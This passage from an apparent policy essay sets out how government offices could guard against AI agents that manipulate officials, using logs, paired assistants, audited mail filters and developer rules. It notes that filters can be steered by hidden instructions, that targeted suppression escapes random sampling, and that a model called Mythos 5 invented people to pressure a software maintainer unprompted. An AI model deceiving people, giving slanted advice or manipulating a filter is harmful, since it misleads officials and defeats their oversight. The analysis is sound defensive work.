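These checks do little about an assistant that the office itself chose to use. In that case, the useful defences come at the fourth and fifth steps, and the first is keeping records. If an office saves its questions and the assistant's replies, an investigator can later look for slanted answers or rerun the same questions on another system. Without records, the investigator has only the staff's memory of advice that seemed good at the time. But the records would also show a politician's doubts, drafts and fallback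 positions, which a lobbyist or a spy would want. An office should probably keep them for a limited time, under the control of someone other than the assistant's supplier.

Using assistants from two companies also reduces how much the office has to check. Suppose the office asks both assistants about 100 yes-or-no decisions. The first gives deliberately wrong advice on five and is right 90% of the time on the rest. If the second is honest, right 90% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, the two will disagree on about 22 decisions, including four or five of the five deliberately wrong answers. The office can then study about 22 decisions closely instead of 100.

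Two assistants can share a bias, so an office also needs independent advice from people. For major decisions, it could ask at least one adviser to write down a view before seeing any AI advice. This guards against the deference that worried the commenter on Rushing's post, but it takes time, and staff under pressure will be tempted to skip it.

### Filters, and who watches them

Shevlin thought he might need his own AI agent to deal with emails from AI agents. Such an agent can filter messages at the first step by checking whether a sender exists, grouping near-identical letters and holding back requests from anyone it can't identify. A small staff couldn't do this by hand for thousands of messages.

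Installing a filter may replace a small risk with a larger one, because the filter controls which messages an official sees at all, whereas an AI correspondent still has to earn the official's attention. Language models also sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they process, so an attacker could write messages that manipulate the filter without having to win over the official.

How serious this is depends on what the filter can do and whether anybody checks it. A staff member can detect general carelessness easily by reading a random sample of the rejected mail. If 3% of the rejected messages deserved an answer, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Targeted suppression is harder to detect. If the filter hid only the letters from one troublesome adviser, and these made up one in ten thousand rejected messages, the same sample would include one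 about 1% of the time. To catch this, the office would have to send test letters or give important contacts a route that bypasses the filter.

The objection seems strong against a system that filters the mail, summarises it and advises on the reply, as in Rushing's story. It is much weaker against a filter that only sorts, comes from a different supplier than the office's assistant and leaves every message where staff can find it. Human gatekeepers also lose and misjudge letters, and nobody checks a sample of their work.

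### What AI developers have promised

Developers can intervene before the first step by training models to refuse, and at any later step by monitoring how customers use them. The three leading American companies have changed their approaches in different ways since 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, originally listed persuasion among four kinds of capability to track. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would instead address it through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe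 harm.

The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy published in 2025 had no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited lobbying content in general until September 2025, when a revision narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive political uses and the targeting of voters. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which instructs them not to manipulate people and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

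None of these thresholds deals specifically with an agent that writes to strangers. Google's comes closest, but it concerns severe harm, and befriending several officials may not look severely harmful until one of them makes an important decision. Bans on lobbying or deception cover more ordinary cases, but they are hard to enforce against cultivation because most of the messages are harmless on their own. For example, Jia Tan's emails would have looked like those of a helpful programmer to a company that checked them one at a time.

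Training is also an imperfect safeguard. Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. An operator who dislikes a company's rules can use an open model, which anyone can run without supervision. The 2025 persuasion experiments showed that users can also make such models considerably more persuasive. Company rules probably restrain careless customers and the companies' own models most, and a foreign intelligence service least.

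### What the defences cost

People have a right to write to those who govern them. The First Amendment protects this right in the United States, and the EU's agreement on lobbying explicitly leaves the right to petition the European Parliament intact. A rule that made every AI-assisted letter reportable would cover a pensioner who asked a chatbot to tidy a complaint. Foreign-agent law already has this problem. Covington's *FARA* (2026) warns that a literal reading could require registration for some routine activities of charities, universities and think tanks.

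Filters can do similar harm without any law. An office that discarded mail because it read like AI writing would lose letters from people who use AI because they write poorly or are writing in a second language. In the experiments on legislators, writers from ethnic minorities already got fewer replies. An office can avoid much of this harm by checking whether senders are real constituents and ignoring how they wrote the letter.

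People who can't pay a lobbyist have the most to gain from AI help. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted 42 lobbying engagements about AI with British and Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and eleven times as many in 2025, while communities remained shut out. An AI agent could help a village that opposes a data centre to find the right official, read the planning documents and write a competent objection. A blanket ban on AI outreach would deprive the village of this help without restricting the data centre's human lobbyists.

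Logging contacts reduces privacy. Constituents write to legislators about illnesses, debts and immigration cases, and whistleblowers write in confidence. Some of them will stop writing if every contact goes into a central file. A narrower rule requiring staff to report only unknown correspondents who write repeatedly about policy would protect most of these people and still cover most of the threat.

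Offices that avoid AI advice altogether also lose any benefit from it. In the earlier example, the official is right in 80 of 100 decisions and the honest assistant in 90. If p is the chance that the assistant is deliberately giving bad advice on a particular decision, following that advice leads to the right choice with probability 0.9(1 − p). This is lower than the official's own 0.8 only when p is more than one in nine, or about 11%. The chance is presumably far below 11% for a road scheme or a school budget, but an office might reasonably fear that it is higher than 11% when deciding whether to restrict the company that makes the assistant. There are few such decisions, and the office could make them without the assistant while using it for everything else.
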